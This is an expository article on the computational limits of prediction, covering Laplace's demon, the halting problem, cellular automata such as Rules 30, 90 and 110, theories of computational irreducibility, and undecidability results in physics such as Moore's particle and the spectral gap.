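# Computational limits on predicting the future and on simulating physical systems

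## What predicting a system by computation involves

Predicting a system by computation means using a description of its present state and a rule for how it changes to calculate the answer to a question about its later state. Astronomers predict eclipses this way, and weather services predict rain. Computation theory and physics both help determine what such calculations can predict. Computation theory, a branch of mathematics, studies which questions a machine can answer at all and how much time and memory it needs to answer them. Physics provides the rules for how systems change, and physical laws also limit the measurements a forecast starts from and the machines that compute it.

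The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre Simon Laplace gave the classic description of perfect prediction in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), which grew out of a 1795 lecture. He imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. For such an intelligence, "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace held that a molecule of air follows its path as surely as a planet does, and that the two seem different only because of human ignorance. He wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from this intelligence.

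His picture conflates determinism with predictability. Determinism is the claim that the world's state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Predictability is the claim that a predictor can work out the future beforehand with the knowledge and computing power it has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the two are "simply not logically connected at all" where humans and other finite agents are concerned. A deterministic world can be unpredictable to every predictor inside it, because the calculation may need more computing power than any of them could have. Chance processes can also be predictable in some respects. If the tosses of a fair coin are pure chance, nobody can reliably predict the next one, but anyone can predict that a million tosses will give between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent heads, with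 less than a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong.

### What a prediction task consists of

As the coin example shows, calling a system unpredictable means little without specifying the prediction task. A task consists of a starting description of the system, a time span, a permitted error, and a question about the later state. Changing any of these can greatly change the difficulty, even though the system and its laws stay the same.

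How much information and calculation a prediction needs depends on what is being predicted and how precisely. For example, a two-kilowatt kettle takes about 168 seconds to bring one litre of water from 20 °C to the boil, because each degree of warming takes about 4.2 kilojoules and 80 degrees take about 335. Three measurements and a line of arithmetic are enough for this prediction if an error of ten seconds or so is acceptable. Predicting the time to a hundredth of a second also requires the air pressure, the heat lost through the walls and the exact voltage at the socket. Predicting where on the heating plate the first bubble will form requires details of microscopic scratches and the air trapped in them. Predicting where one particular molecule will be after a minute requires a starting description of roughly 3 × 10²⁵ molecules. A longer time span does not necessarily make prediction harder,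 since no calculation is needed to predict that the water will be at room temperature a day after the kettle is switched off.

One of Laplace's own examples shows how a smaller permitted error requires more work. The astronomer Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single object and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. To give a more precise date, Alexis Clairaut had to work out how Jupiter and Saturn had disturbed its orbit. After what Laplace called "immense calculations", he predicted that the comet would pass closest to the sun near the start of April 1759. It did so in mid-March, about three weeks early. Laplace still counted the forecast as verified, which is reasonable for an orbit of about 76 years.

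Clairaut's calculation and the kettle calculation also differ in kind. Simulating a system means calculating its future by applying its rule step by step. A shortcut makes the same prediction with far less work, as the kettle calculation does by going directly to the boiling point without following the water from second to second. Much of the dispute about the limits of prediction concerns which tasks have shortcuts. Discussing this precisely requires systems whose rules are completely known and whose steps can be counted.

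### Simple machines and the halting problem

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at the same time, each taking its new value from its own value and its neighbours' values by a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row, each cell is white (0) or black (1), and its new value depends only on itself and the cells to its left and right. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A rule's number is its eight outputs read as a binary number, so the rule with outputs 01011010 is Rule 90. The rule and the cells' values can be known exactly, so any difficulty in predicting the automaton's future comes from the calculation alone.

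A Turing machine, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer in which a head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of instructions. Some Turing machines are universal, which means that they can carry out any computation if the right program is on the tape at the start. Other systems can also be universal, including the cellular automaton Rule 110. The physicist Stephen Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, describes how the proof for Rule 110 takes distinct moving structures found in its rows and assembles them into a system already known to be universal. Any question about what a program will do can therefore be restated as a question about how a row of black and white cells will change under Rule 110.

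Some questions about programs have no general method of solution. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Suppose that some program H always gave the right answer. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite, looping forever if H answers "stops" and stopping if H answers "runs forever". H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. A class of yes-or-no questions is called undecidable when no single program answers all of them correctly, and every universal system has undecidable questions about what it will eventually do. As Wolfram points out, however, universality concerns what happens for some starting states, and it does not establish anything about a particular starting state or about how long a given calculation must take.

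### How the work grows

The halting problem does not apply to a question with a fixed end date. For a cellular automaton, for example, one can run the rule until that date. The difficulty then depends on the amount of work, and complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input.

A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Running a cellular automaton for n steps from n specified cells takes about n² cell updates, so this forward prediction problem is in P.

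The backward question, whether any starting row leads to a given final row, can be much harder. Anyone can check a proposed answer by running the rule, but there may be 2ⁿ candidates to try. Problems whose solutions are quick to check make up the class NP, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. F. Green showed in 1987 that the backward question is already NP-hard for one rule in which cells depend only on their nearest neighbours, a result that Condrey (2026) cites in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method, but no one has proved it.

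P-complete problems are the hardest problems in P. With one processor for each cell, a parallel computer can do the n² updates above in only n rounds. For a P-complete problem, computer scientists think that adding more processors cannot cut the rounds to a tiny fraction of n, because a method that did this for one such problem would do it for every problem in P.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. One example is whether a two-state cellular automaton on a ring of n cells will ever show a certain pattern. A program has to store only the current row and a step counter, but it may have to run for up to 2ⁿ steps before the ring repeats an earlier state. When Wolfram ran Rule 30 on rings of up to a few dozen cells, the repetition period grew roughly as 2 to the power 0.63n.

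All these labels describe the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of a given size. The inputs people usually encounter may be far easier.

### A shortcut that works, and a rule without one

In Rule 90 a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. This is addition modulo 2: add the neighbours and keep only whether the sum is odd. Start from a single black cell at position 0. The online encyclopedia MathWorld gives the rows that follow, both as patterns and as the binary numbers they spell:

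| Step t | t in binary | Row (1 = black) | Row read as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10001 | 17 |
| 3 | 11 | 1010101 | 85 |
| 4 | 100 | 100000001 | 257 |
| 5 | 101 | 10100000101 | 1285 |

Each row is a line of Pascal's triangle with odd numbers colored black and even numbers white. Every number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it. Wolfram's note *Pascal's triangle and rule 90* gives the exact formula. When n + t is even, the cell at position n after t steps equals the binomial coefficient C(t, k) modulo 2, where k = (n + t)/2. When n + t is odd, the cell is white.

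This only replaces one long calculation with another, since binomial coefficients become huge. The calculation can be shortened because C(t, k) is odd exactly when every binary digit that is 1 in k is also 1 in t, which Édouard Lucas found in 1877, according to Wolfram's *History* of Pascal's triangle. Algebra shows why the digits matter. One step of Rule 90 multiplies the pattern by (1/x + x), where the powers of x record the positions of the black cells. Modulo 2, the square of a sum is the sum of the squares, because the cross term appears twice and vanishes. Squaring twice shows that four steps multiply the pattern by (1/x⁴ + x⁴), and in general 2ʲ steps copy it 2ʲ places to the left and 2ʲ places to the right.

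For t = 5, the binary digits are 101, or 4 + 1, so the black cells must lie at ±4 ±1, which gives −5, −3, 3 and 5. The binomial coefficients give the same positions. The line for t = 5 is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, which is odd at k = 0, 1, 4 and 5, and substituting these into n = 2k − 5 gives the same four cells. The row from −5 to 5 is 10100000101, as in the table.

The trick is not needed at t = 5, but at t = 1,000,000 running the rule takes about 10¹² cell updates. The number one million has only 20 binary digits, and seven of them are 1s, so that row contains 2⁷ = 128 black cells among about two million. Comparing 20 pairs of digits is enough to determine whether any given cell is black. The method also works for other starting rows. Because the rule only adds, each black cell in the starting row produces its own copy of the pattern, and adding the copies modulo 2 gives the result.

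Rule 30 sets a cell's new value to the sum, modulo 2, of the left neighbour and "centre or right neighbour", which is 1 if at least one of those two cells is black. With the three cells as p, q and r, this is p + q + r + qr modulo 2. Without the product qr it would be Rule 150, which is purely additive and has its own digit shortcut. The product makes Rule 30 non-additive. Condrey describes the "or" as a latch because, once the centre cell is black, the right neighbour makes no difference. The contributions of separate starting cells therefore no longer combine independently.

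Nobody knows a formula for the centre column of Rule 30, the values that the starting cell takes at successive steps. The direct method needs about n² updates to reach the nth value. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether any method needs less than about n operations. He suspects that none does, and that the rule is computationally irreducible, meaning that no shortcut exists. The question was still open in September 2026, when *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) showed that any machine that computes the column by reading the binary digits of the row number from last to first needs at least 8,191 internal states. By comparison, a machine with four states can compute the column next to the centre of Rule 150 from the binary digits of the row number. The result does not rule out larger machines for Rule 30 or quite different methods.

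### Four ways to fall short of Laplace's intelligence

Rule 30 isolates one obstacle to prediction, the amount of computation required. Its rule and starting state are known exactly, but the only known method of prediction may take too long to be useful. Predicting other systems can involve three further obstacles. The question may be undecidable, meaning that no general method for answering it exists. The data may be too imprecise, because measurements always contain some error, and in a chaotic system even a tiny error grows until it ruins the forecast. The predictor may also be part of the world it predicts. Unlike Laplace's intelligence, which observes from outside, a real forecaster has to account for its own calculations and for how people respond to the forecast. These obstacles are independent, so removing one does not remove the others, and a faster computer, for example, does not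 make up for a missing measurement.

Some people accept all four limits but deny that they usually matter. They argue that the theorems concern worst cases, exact answers or unlimited time spans, and that people rarely need any of these to make plans. For example, someone may need to know when a kettle will boil, but not where the first bubble will form.

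## The view that many systems cannot be predicted faster than they run

In 1985 Wolfram argued that the only way to find out what many natural systems will do is to simulate them step by step. He called such systems computationally irreducible. His argument starts from the fact that a computer is itself a physical system. When astronomers use a formula to find where a planet will be in a century, they need far fewer steps than if they followed the planet along its orbit. Wolfram thought that such shortcuts are possible only if the predicting device can perform more sophisticated computations than the system it predicts. But many physical systems seem to be universal, so a computer is no more powerful than they are. Wolfram concluded that a computer cannot in general work out their future in fewer steps than they take.

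Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that systems are usually computationally irreducible, meaning that they cannot be predicted faster than they run. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he based this on a broader conjecture, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. He distinguishes the resulting limit from chaos, because someone who knew an irreducible system's rule and starting state exactly would still have to do all the work. Wolfram compares the work needed to predict t steps with the number of digits in t. For nested patterns such as Rule 90's, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of digits. For an irreducible system, one may have to follow all t steps, so each additional binary digit doubles the work.

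"Faster" here means in fewer steps, not fewer seconds. A new laptop runs an old computer's programs in less time without taking a shortcut. Counting steps is ambiguous for cellular automata, because Rule 30 updates its whole row in one step, while a single-processor computer updates the cells one by one. A program could therefore do much less work than a direct simulation and still need more steps than the automaton.

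### Why no program can outrun every other program

The general part of Wolfram's argument has a proof similar to the one for the halting problem. Suppose that a program P could predict every other program in half its running time. That is, given the text of any program, an input and a deadline of T steps, P would always report correctly, within T/2 steps, whether the program will have printed "yes" by the deadline.

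One can then write a program D that takes a deadline T as input. D runs P on D's own text, with T as both the input and the deadline, and prints the opposite of P's answer. If T is a million, P finishes by step 500,000. Passing the data to P and printing a word might take D a few thousand more steps, so D finishes well before the deadline. D prints "no" if P's answer is that D will print "yes", and prints "yes" otherwise. P is wrong either way, so P cannot exist.

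P fails whenever it leaves D enough time to print an answer, so the proof does not depend on the exact factor of two. It does need some deadline, because without one P could run each program to the end and report the result. On D, P would then run forever and never give a wrong answer. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, quote a version of the proof by the physicist Seth Lloyd, which shows that any general method for working out what a decision-maker will decide must sometimes take longer than the decision itself.

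*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) derives a more quantitative limit from the time hierarchy theorem, according to which machines can solve more problems if they have somewhat more time. For example, a machine can solve some problems in about n²(log n)² steps but not in about n². A universal machine can run the programs for all these problems with little loss of speed. A method that sped up the universal machine by much more than (log n)² would speed up those programs too, which would contradict the theorem. Quantum computing has a comparable result, the no-fast-forwarding theorem.

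These results rule out a single shortcut that works for every system, but they do not show that any particular natural system lacks a shortcut of its own. Astronomers can predict eclipses even though D exists, because the moon's motion, unlike D's behavior, does not depend on the prediction.

Nearly every program has a somewhat faster equivalent. By the linear speed-up theorem, if a Turing machine takes f(n) steps, then for any ε > 0 another machine does the same job in εf(n) + n steps. The faster machine packs several symbols into one. For Rule 30, one could prepare a table that lists, for each possible row of 20 cells, what the middle ten cells will be five steps later. The table has 2²⁰ entries, about a million, and each lookup replaces about fifty cell updates. This does not conflict with the proof about P, since each faster machine is designed for one slower machine, whereas P would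 have to handle all of them.

In *The Slowdown Theorem* (2018), Gorard tries to prove that some physical systems are irreducible. The proof assumes that every machine has a faster counterpart, then constructs a machine that runs its own counterpart and does the opposite. But assuming that a counterpart exists does not provide a way to find it. The construction works only if a single program can find the counterpart of every machine, quickly enough to leave time to contradict it, so the proof rules out only a universal shortcut of this kind.

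In Gorard's example, a computer's output sets the position of a cannon, which fires a particle at a wedge that deflects it up or down. Only the computer's output is hard to predict, since the particle's path is easy to work out once the cannon's position is known. Gorard's definition of reducibility is also a problem because it requires only that another machine can get the same result for one fixed input in fewer steps. As Zwirn and Delahaye note, the fastest program for a single case just prints the answer, so almost any long calculation with a short answer is reducible under this definition.

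### Attempts to define irreducibility

Zwirn and Delahaye consider it too strict to define an automaton as irreducible only if finding row n requires computing rows 1 to n − 1 first. A program could compute every row with black and white swapped, then swap the colours back at the end. It would find row n without producing the automaton's own earlier rows, but it would hardly be a shortcut.

They therefore define a program as following approximately the same path as the automaton if one fixed, quick conversion program can turn the program's intermediate results into the automaton's successive rows. They call an automaton irreducible if every program that computes row n for all n follows its path in this sense. They then prove that no program can compute row n of an irreducible automaton faster than the best step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor. The proof takes any program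 for row n and inserts the conversion after each intermediate result. This adds little to the running time, and the modified program is a simulation because it produces every row in order. It cannot be faster than the fastest simulation, so the original program cannot be much faster either.

The definition is hard to get right. The 2011 version allows the conversion only a vanishing fraction of the average time per step, which is too short even to write out a row of 2n + 1 cells. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) relaxes this limit to a fixed multiple of the average.

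A more serious difficulty is that programs do not have to work row by row. The cells, each with a position x and a step t, can be grouped into diagonals with the same value of x + t. Each cell depends on one cell from each of the two previous diagonals and on one earlier cell from its own diagonal. A program can fill in the pattern one diagonal at a time, keeping only the last two in memory. The final cells of the diagonals make up row n. This takes about n² updates, just like the direct simulation, but no earlier row is ever complete in memory. Unless there is a quick way to reconstruct the earlier rows from the diagonals, the automaton counts as reducible under the definition even though the program saves no work.

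Zwirn and Delahaye list systems that might satisfy their definition, but they do not prove that any particular system does. Three of the candidates have shortcuts (the powers of 2 written in decimal, the factorials and the prime numbers), while Rule 30 and Rule 110 remain candidates. One can calculate 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with nine squarings and five doublings, instead of doubling 999 times. For large n, calculating 2ⁿ this way is much faster than listing every power, even allowing for the time it takes to multiply long numbers. Grouping the factors of n! gives a similar shortcut. Number theorists can count the primes below a bound without listing them, which lets them find the nth prime without finding all the earlier ones.

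In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), Zwirn acknowledges that computing a power of 3 does not require computing every earlier power, and proposes a less familiar function instead. This function adds up the kth binary digit of 3ᵏ for every k up to n and returns the first bit of the sum. Zwirn also has to assume that each function discussed has a fastest program, up to a constant factor. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some artificial problems have no fastest program, because every program for them has a much faster alternative. In 2023 Zwirn still described the existence of any irreducible function as an open problem.

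Complicated behaviour is not good evidence of irreducibility. Zwirn includes Langton's ant among the systems whose irreducibility remains to be demonstrated. The ant moves around a grid of black and white squares. At each step it turns right on a black square or left on a white one, changes the square's colour, and moves forward one square. Its path looks random for about 10,000 steps, and then it builds a straight track by repeating the same 104-step pattern. If the ant starts on a blank grid, an easy shortcut for every later step is to store the irregular part and use the repeating pattern for the rest. Someone who watched only the first 9,000 steps would have had no reason to expect such a shortcut.

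Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, searched for shortcuts systematically. They ran every Turing machine of a certain type with two symbols and two or three states, almost three million machines, on 21 different inputs. If a machine had not finished after 1,000 steps, they used a program to extrapolate its output from the outputs for other inputs. For example, the program would fill the gap in 3, 6, 9, 12, _, 18 with 15. A correct guess may save a long computation, but a failed one shows only that this program did not find a shortcut. The researchers note that Wolfram does not seem to specify whether irreducibility means that no shortcut exists or only that none is known. Experiments like theirs can support only the second claim.

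### Irreducibility and agency

Krumm and Müller ask whether a deterministic agent can be the source of its own actions, so they set aside the question of speed. They imagine a computer that predicts what a cook called John will choose for breakfast by simulating his flat, body and brain, but may finish only after breakfast. They argue that this delay is irrelevant to John's freedom, which depends on whether the computer had to reproduce his thoughts and emotions to get the right answer. They say that a process has computational sourcehood if successful predictions of it, however slow, typically have to contain copies of its successive states. They conjecture that many processes have this property.

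They have not found a precise version of the conjecture, because it is hard to define when one machine's memory contains a copy of another machine's state. If any computable method of reading the memory is allowed, a machine that only counts steps would contain a copy of any other machine's state, because the reading method could take the step number t from the counter and run the whole simulation itself. Requiring the method to be fast does not solve the problem. If the counter records t as a row of t marks, a method that runs in time proportional to the row's length still has time to simulate t steps.

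Restricting the method to simple operations causes the opposite problem, because it rules out some faithful simulations. A machine could simulate John faithfully while encrypting all of its working memory except the one or two cells in use, and no simple method could then read his state from it. Krumm and Müller conclude that the relation between the two machines should preserve structure, so that similar states of one correspond to similar states of the other.

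Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims to prove that any truly autonomous system is unpredictable from the outside. Azadi defines an autonomous system as one that has internal states that do not depend only on its current input, generates some of its actions from internal logic, and can read and change its environment. The first theorem is that such a system must be universal if it aims to achieve arbitrary goals. A heating controller that keeps a schedule in memory meets the three conditions without being universal, so the theorem depends entirely on the phrase "arbitrary goals". If these goals include running any program, the theorem assumes its conclusion. If they do not, the proof shows only that someone could design an autonomous system to be universal.

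Azadi's second theorem is that some questions about an autonomous system's future are undecidable. Once the system is assumed to be universal, this is just the halting problem. In the third theorem, Azadi goes beyond the definitions and infers irreducibility from undecidability, but the inference is invalid. A counterexample is a universal machine with a clock that carries out one step of its program only when the clock reaches a power of two. Predicting its state after a million ticks takes only 20 steps of simulation, but whether it will ever stop is still undecidable.

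The formal definition of irreducibility in Azadi's paper also fails. It requires the shortest program that turns the input into the output to be about as long as the process's running time. But the process itself is such a program, and its length stays the same however long it runs, so no process with a growing running time can meet the requirement. Another proof assumes that Rule 110 is irreducible, but only its universality has been established. Azadi's theorems therefore do not provide independent evidence that agents are irreducible.

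### Results for Rule 110 and sandpiles

Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting the cellular automaton Rule 110 is P-complete, where predicting means determining the colour of a given cell after t steps from a given starting row. Matthew Cook had already proved that Rule 110 is universal, but in his construction the automaton could take exponentially longer than the computation it simulated. Neary and Woods found a construction in which the slowdown is only polynomial. One can therefore turn any problem in P into a question about a Rule 110 cell with modest extra computation.

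Parallel computers therefore cannot always predict t steps of Rule 110 in time that grows only as a power of log t, unless they can solve every problem in P comparably fast. Nobody has proved that this is impossible, so the limit rests on a conjecture. It also concerns only the worst case, and it allows smaller savings, such as reducing n² operations to n^1.5.

In the sandpile model from physics, each site of a grid holds grains of sand, and a site with too many grains topples by passing one to each neighbour, which may make the neighbours topple too. Cristopher Moore and Martin Nilsson showed in 1999 that predicting the final arrangement is P-complete in three or more dimensions. In one dimension, they found methods faster than simulation, including a parallel one whose running time grows only as (log n)³ for n sites. They left the two-dimensional case open. Sandpiles in one and three dimensions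 follow the same kind of simple rule and can both produce long avalanches, so one cannot tell from the rule's simplicity whether a shortcut exists.

Rule 110 has no general shortcut comparable to Rule 90's, a conclusion that does not depend on any conjecture. The digit method for Rule 90 finds a cell's colour in a time that grows only modestly with the number of digits in t. Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown, so a similar method that worked for every starting row would complete exponentially long calculations in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. This supports Wolfram's view for one very simple system, although particular starting rows may still be easy to predict.

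### How much work can be saved

Some programs can skip an enormous number of steps when a pattern contains repetition. The best-known example is Hashlife, which the American programmer Bill Gosper published in 1984. People use it mainly for the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. As Zwirn describes the rules, a dead cell becomes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell survives if it has two or three.

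In the Game of Life, a cell's influence spreads at most one cell per step. A block of 1,024 by 1,024 cells therefore determines what its central 512 by 512 cells will be 256 steps later. The Hashlife algorithm stores this result and looks it up whenever the same block appears again. For a new block, it finds the centres of nine overlapping 512 by 512 blocks 128 steps later. It combines these nine centres into four overlapping 512 by 512 blocks and moves each forward another 128 steps. The centres of these four blocks together form the result. Hashlife calculates the smaller blocks in the same way, down to blocks of a few cells.

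Hashlife works extremely well for a pattern such as the glider gun, which emits a small moving shape every 30 steps. The same blocks keep recurring, so Hashlife can advance the pattern by trillions of steps with little computation. In an irregular pattern, blocks seldom repeat, and storing and looking them up can make Hashlife slower than direct simulation. Hashlife does not need anyone to discover a formula beforehand, but it can only exploit repetition already in the pattern. Coarse-graining saves computation in a different way, by making some large-scale features of apparently irreducible automata predictable.

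*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proves that any computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine with several tapes can be done using memory proportional to √(t log t). The best previous bound, from 1975, was t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the memory from about 25 billion units to about six million.

The proof divides the calculation into blocks of steps and treats the result of each block as a function of the results of a few earlier ones. This produces a tree in which the value at each branching point depends on the values below it. James Cook and Ian Mertz had published a method in 2024 that evaluates such trees with very little memory by using the same storage for several values at once. The method takes much more time because it keeps recalculating earlier results instead of storing them, so it is not a shortcut in Wolfram's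 sense.

Williams's theorem also does not help with Rule 30. Directly simulating n steps takes about n² updates but only requires storing the current row of up to 2n + 1 cells, so its memory use is already close to the square root of its running time. Williams also uses the theorem to prove that some explicit problems solvable with memory proportional to n require nearly n² steps on a Turing machine with several tapes. Mathematicians have not managed to prove that Rule 30 also requires a substantial amount of time.

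### The Rule 30 prizes

In 2019, Wolfram announced three prizes for settling questions about the centre column of Rule 30. Each is worth $10,000, according to Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces 30000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*. The questions are whether computing the column's nth cell takes at least on the order of n operations, whether the column always remains non-periodic, and whether black and white occur equally often in it on average.

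All three problems appear to be still open in autumn 2026. Condrey's theorem of that year, that no finite starting pattern produces a constant column, excludes only the simplest kind of repetition. If the column eventually repeated, there would be an immediate shortcut, as there is for Langton's ant. But a proof that it never repeats, or that black and white are evenly balanced, would not rule out a shortcut, because a sequence can have both properties and still be easy to compute. A proof that computing the nth cell takes at least n operations would win the prize for the third problem, but it would still allow methods much faster than the direct one, which takes about n² operations. For example, a method that took n^1.5 operations would reduce the work for the millionth cell from about a trillion operations to about a billion.

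## The view that some questions about the future cannot be computed at all

Simulating an irreducible system may be slow, but it eventually shows what the system will be doing on a given date. Other questions are not about a particular date, and mathematicians have proved that some classes of them are undecidable, like the halting problem. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) reviews such results in mechanics, fluid dynamics and quantum physics, most of them less than fifteen years old. Typical questions are whether a particle will ever enter a certain region, or whether a material keeps some property however large the sample is.

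### Building a computer inside a physical model

Most of the proofs use a physical model whose motion carries out a computation, so that a question about the motion becomes a question about a program. Suppose that for every program one can compute a starting position from which a particle reaches a marked region if and only if the program stops. A program that could always predict whether the particle reaches the region could then solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, no program can make the prediction in every case.

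A proof that some question about the future cannot be computed is more informative when it covers a narrower class of systems. Tachikawa (2022), in *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory*, points out that an early result by Robert Geroch and James Hartle covered all of classical mechanics. The result was unsurprising, because classical mechanics obviously allows people to build computers. In 1982, Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli had described a model of computation with much simpler parts, in which hard frictionless balls perform logical operations by bouncing off each other. A ball on a certain path stands for 1, and an empty path stands for 0. A long computation in this model needs many balls.

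### Moore's particle

In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving in a closed box can simulate a Turing machine. The machine's unlimited tape can only be stored in the particle's position, which is possible in principle because a position is a number and can have infinitely many digits.

The encoding is easiest to follow in decimal digits. The digit 0 stands for a blank cell, and 1 and 2 stand for the two symbols the machine writes. The digits of a number x list the cell under the machine's head and then the cells to its right. The digits of a number y list the cells to the left of the head, nearest first. If the head is on a 1 and the cells, reading outward from the head, are 2, 2 on the right and 2, 1 on the left, then x = 0.122 and y = 0.21. Together, x and y specify a point in a square.

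Suppose the machine's instruction is to replace the 1 with a 2 and move right. The head is now on the next 2, so x becomes 0.22. The symbol just written is now in the nearest cell on the left, so y becomes 0.221. The new x is 10x − 1 and the new y is (y + 2)/10. These formulas work for every tape with a 1 under the head, however long it is. An instruction to move left stretches y and squeezes x instead.

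One step of the machine therefore cuts the square into a few strips, stretches each strip tenfold in one direction, squeezes it tenfold in the other, and moves it somewhere else. The machine also has a finite number of internal states, and each can have its own square on the floor of the box.

Moore used mirrors to make the particle follow these formulas. The particle flies up from the floor, and its starting point encodes x and y. Flat mirrors can send particles from different strips along different routes. The gaps between the strips leave room for the edges of the mirrors. For example, an x whose first digit after the point is 0 is at most 0.0222…, and one whose first digit is 1 is at least 0.1. Parabolic mirrors can do the stretching. A particle that arrives parallel to the axis of a parabola bounces through its focus, and a second parabola with the same focus sends it off parallel again.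 If the second parabola has ten times the focal length of the first, two particles that arrive a millimetre apart leave a centimetre apart. More mirrors return the particle to the floor for the next step.

The particle lands in the halting state's square if and only if the program stops, so no program can predict in every case whether the particle will ever land there. According to Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, virtually any question about the particle's long-term behaviour is undecidable. Moore also suggested replacing the mirrors with a smooth force field, but Tachikawa finds that part of the argument not very precise.

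The stretching makes the particle extremely sensitive to its starting position, but this sensitivity does not cause the undecidability, which would remain even if someone knew the position exactly. Moore's machine has an infinite tape, and a real box could hold only a small part of it. If the floor is a metre wide, the tenth cell of the tape corresponds to differences in position of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, so the box has room for about ten cells on each side of the head.

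### Fluids and systems that settle down

The mathematician Terence Tao suggested in 2016 that a fluid might be able to compute. He hoped to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with viscosity, allow a smooth flow to develop infinite speeds. He proposed building a machine out of fluid that makes ever smaller and faster copies of itself, and showed that this works for an artificially modified version of the equations.

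Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and colleagues showed in 2021 that a fluid without viscosity can carry out any computation. The fluid fills a three-dimensional sphere, a curved space without edges. It is undecidable whether a speck of dust carried by the flow from a given point will ever enter a given region. Their proof builds on Moore's. Each time the current carries the speck back through a certain disc, its position has changed as Moore's formulas require. In 2023 they extended the result to ordinary flat space. These flows keep the tape in the digits of a position, as Moore's box does. Unlike the fluids in these proofs, a real fluid consists of molecules and has some viscosity.

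Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto proved that no program can determine in every case whether a quantum system will reach thermal equilibrium. A cup of coffee reaches equilibrium when it has cooled to room temperature and its state no longer depends on how hot it was. Many isolated quantum systems settle down in a similar way, but some do not. The result holds even for particles in a row that interact only with their nearest neighbours. No program can compute, in general, the average of a simple measurement on such a system over unlimited time.

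### The spectral gap

A quantum system can have only certain energies, and the spectral gap is the difference between the lowest energy and the next one. The gap largely determines how a material behaves at low temperatures. Distant parts of a material with a gap are only weakly correlated, and the material can undergo a phase transition if the gap vanishes. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no program can always determine from a description of the interactions whether a system has a gap.

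The problem concerns a square grid of L by L particles in which only neighbours interact, by the same rule everywhere. For any particular L, the energies are the eigenvalues of a finite matrix, and a program can calculate them to any accuracy. The undecidable question is whether the system is gapped or gapless as L grows without limit. It is gapped if it has a single ground state and the gap between that state's energy and the next stays above some fixed positive value for all large L. It is gapless if the energies above the ground state merge into a continuous range. The definition does not involve time, so the question is about what kind of material the rule describes, not how a piece of it will behave in the future.

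The proof has to make a motionless state depend on a computation. It uses the physicist Richard Feynman's idea of choosing the interactions so that the ground state contains every step of the computation at once, each paired with a clock reading. The interactions encode the program's input n as an angle, and the computation begins by reading the digits of this angle and writing them on the tape. The interactions also add some energy if the computation reaches its halting state.

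The energy added by a single computation shrinks towards zero as the grid grows. Cubitt and colleagues therefore put many copies of the computation on the grid, using tiles designed by the mathematician Raphael Robinson. These tiles can cover the plane only in a pattern that never repeats and that contains squares whose sizes are all the powers of 4. Each square has a copy of the machine along one edge, with a tape as long as the edge. If the program halts, every large enough square adds some energy and the total grows without limit; otherwise, the total never rises above zero.

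The last step combines this system with two simple ones. One has a single state at energy zero, with its other states at least one unit higher. The other is gapless, and its energies are added to those of the computation. If the program halts, the computation raises these energies enough to leave a gap of at least 1 above the zero-energy state. If the program runs forever, they remain the lowest, and the whole system is gapless.

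For an input on which the program halts, a small grid looks gapless, and at some size a gap of 1 appears. No algorithm can calculate, for every input n, a size by which the gap must have appeared if it appears at all, because one could then examine a grid of that size and learn whether the program halts. Physicists often calculate the properties of small samples and extrapolate to large ones. The theorem shows that this cannot be reliable for every conceivable material, but it gives no reason to think that it fails for any known one. The researchers call their models highly artificial. They do not know whether the result survives small changes to the interactions, and the number of states each particle needs is so large that they did not estimate it.

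Later work has made the models somewhat less special. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension*, Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2018) extended the result to particles in a single row. This was unexpected because the tiling trick fails there. With a finite set of tiles, some tile must eventually recur in the row, and the stretch between its two appearances can then repeat forever. Bausch and colleagues instead let the computation divide the row into segments whose length depends on when the program halts. In their models, the gap closes if the program halts, so a row can have a gap of at least 1 until it reaches an uncomputably large length, and then lose it.

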